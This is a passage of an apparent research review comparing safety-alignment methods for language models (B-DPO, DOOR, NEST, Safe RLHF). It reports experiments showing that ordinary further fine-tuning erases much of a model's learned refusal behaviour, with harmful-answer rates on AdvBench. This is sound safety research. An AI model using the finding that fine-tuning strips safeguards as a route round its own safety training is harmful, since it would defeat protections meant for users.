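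General ability changed little after B-DPO. Qwen2's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 71.2% to 72.7%. Mistral's score on a test of helpful, honest and harmless choices fell from 94.6% to 90.5%, though DPO lowered it further, to 88.7%. The researchers used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so they didn't measure over-refusal.

B-DPO and DOOR make opposite corrections for many harmful prompts. When the model has learned the safe answer better than the harmful one, B-DPO raises the safe answer's probability less and lowers the harmful one's more, whereas DOOR keeps training the safe answer directly. B-DPO's loss still depends on a weighted gap between the two answers, so the safe answer could become less likely while the loss falls. B-DPO's good results suggest that the Berkeley group's diagnosis is incomplete, or that the new weights help for a reason other than the one their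 designers give. Training the same models with both methods and tracking the probability of safe answers would help settle this.

### What remains after ordinary fine-tuning

Neither of those two papers tested whether safety survives further fine-tuning. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues did, because they suspected that standard refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful BeaverTails instructions began with the same five words, while the most common opening for harmless instructions appeared in about 1% of replies. They also found that a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. This suggests that a model can learn a stock refusal without connecting it to the particular request.

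Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST) uses safe answers that suit both the request and the model's usual way of writing. For DPO, the model writes 50 answers to each prompt, and the Peking group's reward and cost models then score them for helpfulness $r$ and harm $c$. Among the safe answers, NEST prefers the one with the lowest product $r \times c$, which favours answers that are both useful and clearly safe. The rejected answer is the most harmful one, or a poor safe one if the model wrote nothing harmful.

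For instance, an explanation of the risks might have a reward of 3 and a cost of −4, and a bare refusal a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −6. The products are −12 and −3, so NEST ranks the explanation higher. But the zero point of a reward score, unlike that of a cost score, is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every reward wouldn't change the reward model's rankings, but the products would become −32 and −33, and NEST would rank the bare refusal higher.

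To compare NEST with standard PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the researchers trained each model three times with each kind of pair and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca's instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench.

| Model and pairs | After DPO | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, standard | 0.1 | 75.4 |
| Mistral, NEST | 0.2 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca-7B, standard | 66.3 | 86.8 |
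| Alpaca-7B, NEST | 58.1 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna, standard | 7.6 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna, NEST | 3.5 | 45.8 |

After further fine-tuning, all three models were only 2 to 4 points safer with NEST than with standard pairs. Mistral lost most of its learned safety with either kind of pair. Alpaca and Vicuna lost a little more safety with NEST than with standard pairs, and ended up safer only because they had started safer. So for DPO, the evidence that natural answers make safety last longer is weak.

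A separate comparison of ways to choose the preferred answer raises more doubts about NEST. After further fine-tuning of Alpaca-7B, 60.8% of answers were harmful with NEST's rule and 61.0% with a safe answer chosen at random. Choosing the safe answer most predictable to the original model gave 58.6%, and choosing the least predictable gave 65.8%. Predictability may matter, but NEST's product rule did almost no better than random choice. In this comparison, only 13% of answers were harmful immediately after DPO with NEST, compared with 58% in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

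NEST also skips any prompt where none of the 50 answers is safe enough. That excluded 34% of prompts for Alpaca-7B and about 11% for the other two models. These may be the prompts where a model most needs training.

The evidence for natural answers is better in supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on either fixed refusals or explanations of why each request was harmful, then fine-tuned it on school maths problems. The maths training cut the refusal rate on AdvBench from 61% to 16% for the model trained on fixed refusals. The rate for the model trained on explanations fell by half, from 68% to 34%, which left it refusing about twice as often as the other model. Before the maths training, both models refused about the same share of safe prompts on XSTest, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from a general tendency to refuse.

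### Would Safe RLHF do better?

The main results hold across several model families, though only in models with at most 8 billion parameters. The Berkeley group tested DOOR on Llama and Gemma, and the Beihang group tested B-DPO on Qwen, Mistral and Vicuna. NEST's DPO experiments used Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna, but the last two descend from Meta's LLaMA. Each team was testing its own method.

None of the three papers tests a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF, and NEST uses only Safe RLHF's scoring models. Pandit and colleagues did test a Safe RLHF chatbot with jailbreak prompts, and their own cost model flagged most of its answers, but they didn't fine-tune the chatbot further. Testing of the newer DPO methods also has gaps. For example, Cherednichenko and Klypa leave Suan's resistance to jailbreaks for future work.

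Safe RLHF should be less prone to DPO's relative-gap problem because it scores the chatbot's current answers. If a harmful reply became more likely during training, the chatbot would write it more often and the cost model could penalise it. Ordinary fine-tuning has no cost limit, so the average cost could rise again after Safe RLHF training unless the developer kept the limit in place.

The Beaver chatbots and their cost models are public, so another group could fine-tune Beaver-v3 on harmless data and measure its answers again. Mathematics data would be better for this test than Alpaca's instructions, because Safe RLHF already trains the chatbot to imitate Alpaca's answers, and more of that training might change it less than an unfamiliar task would.
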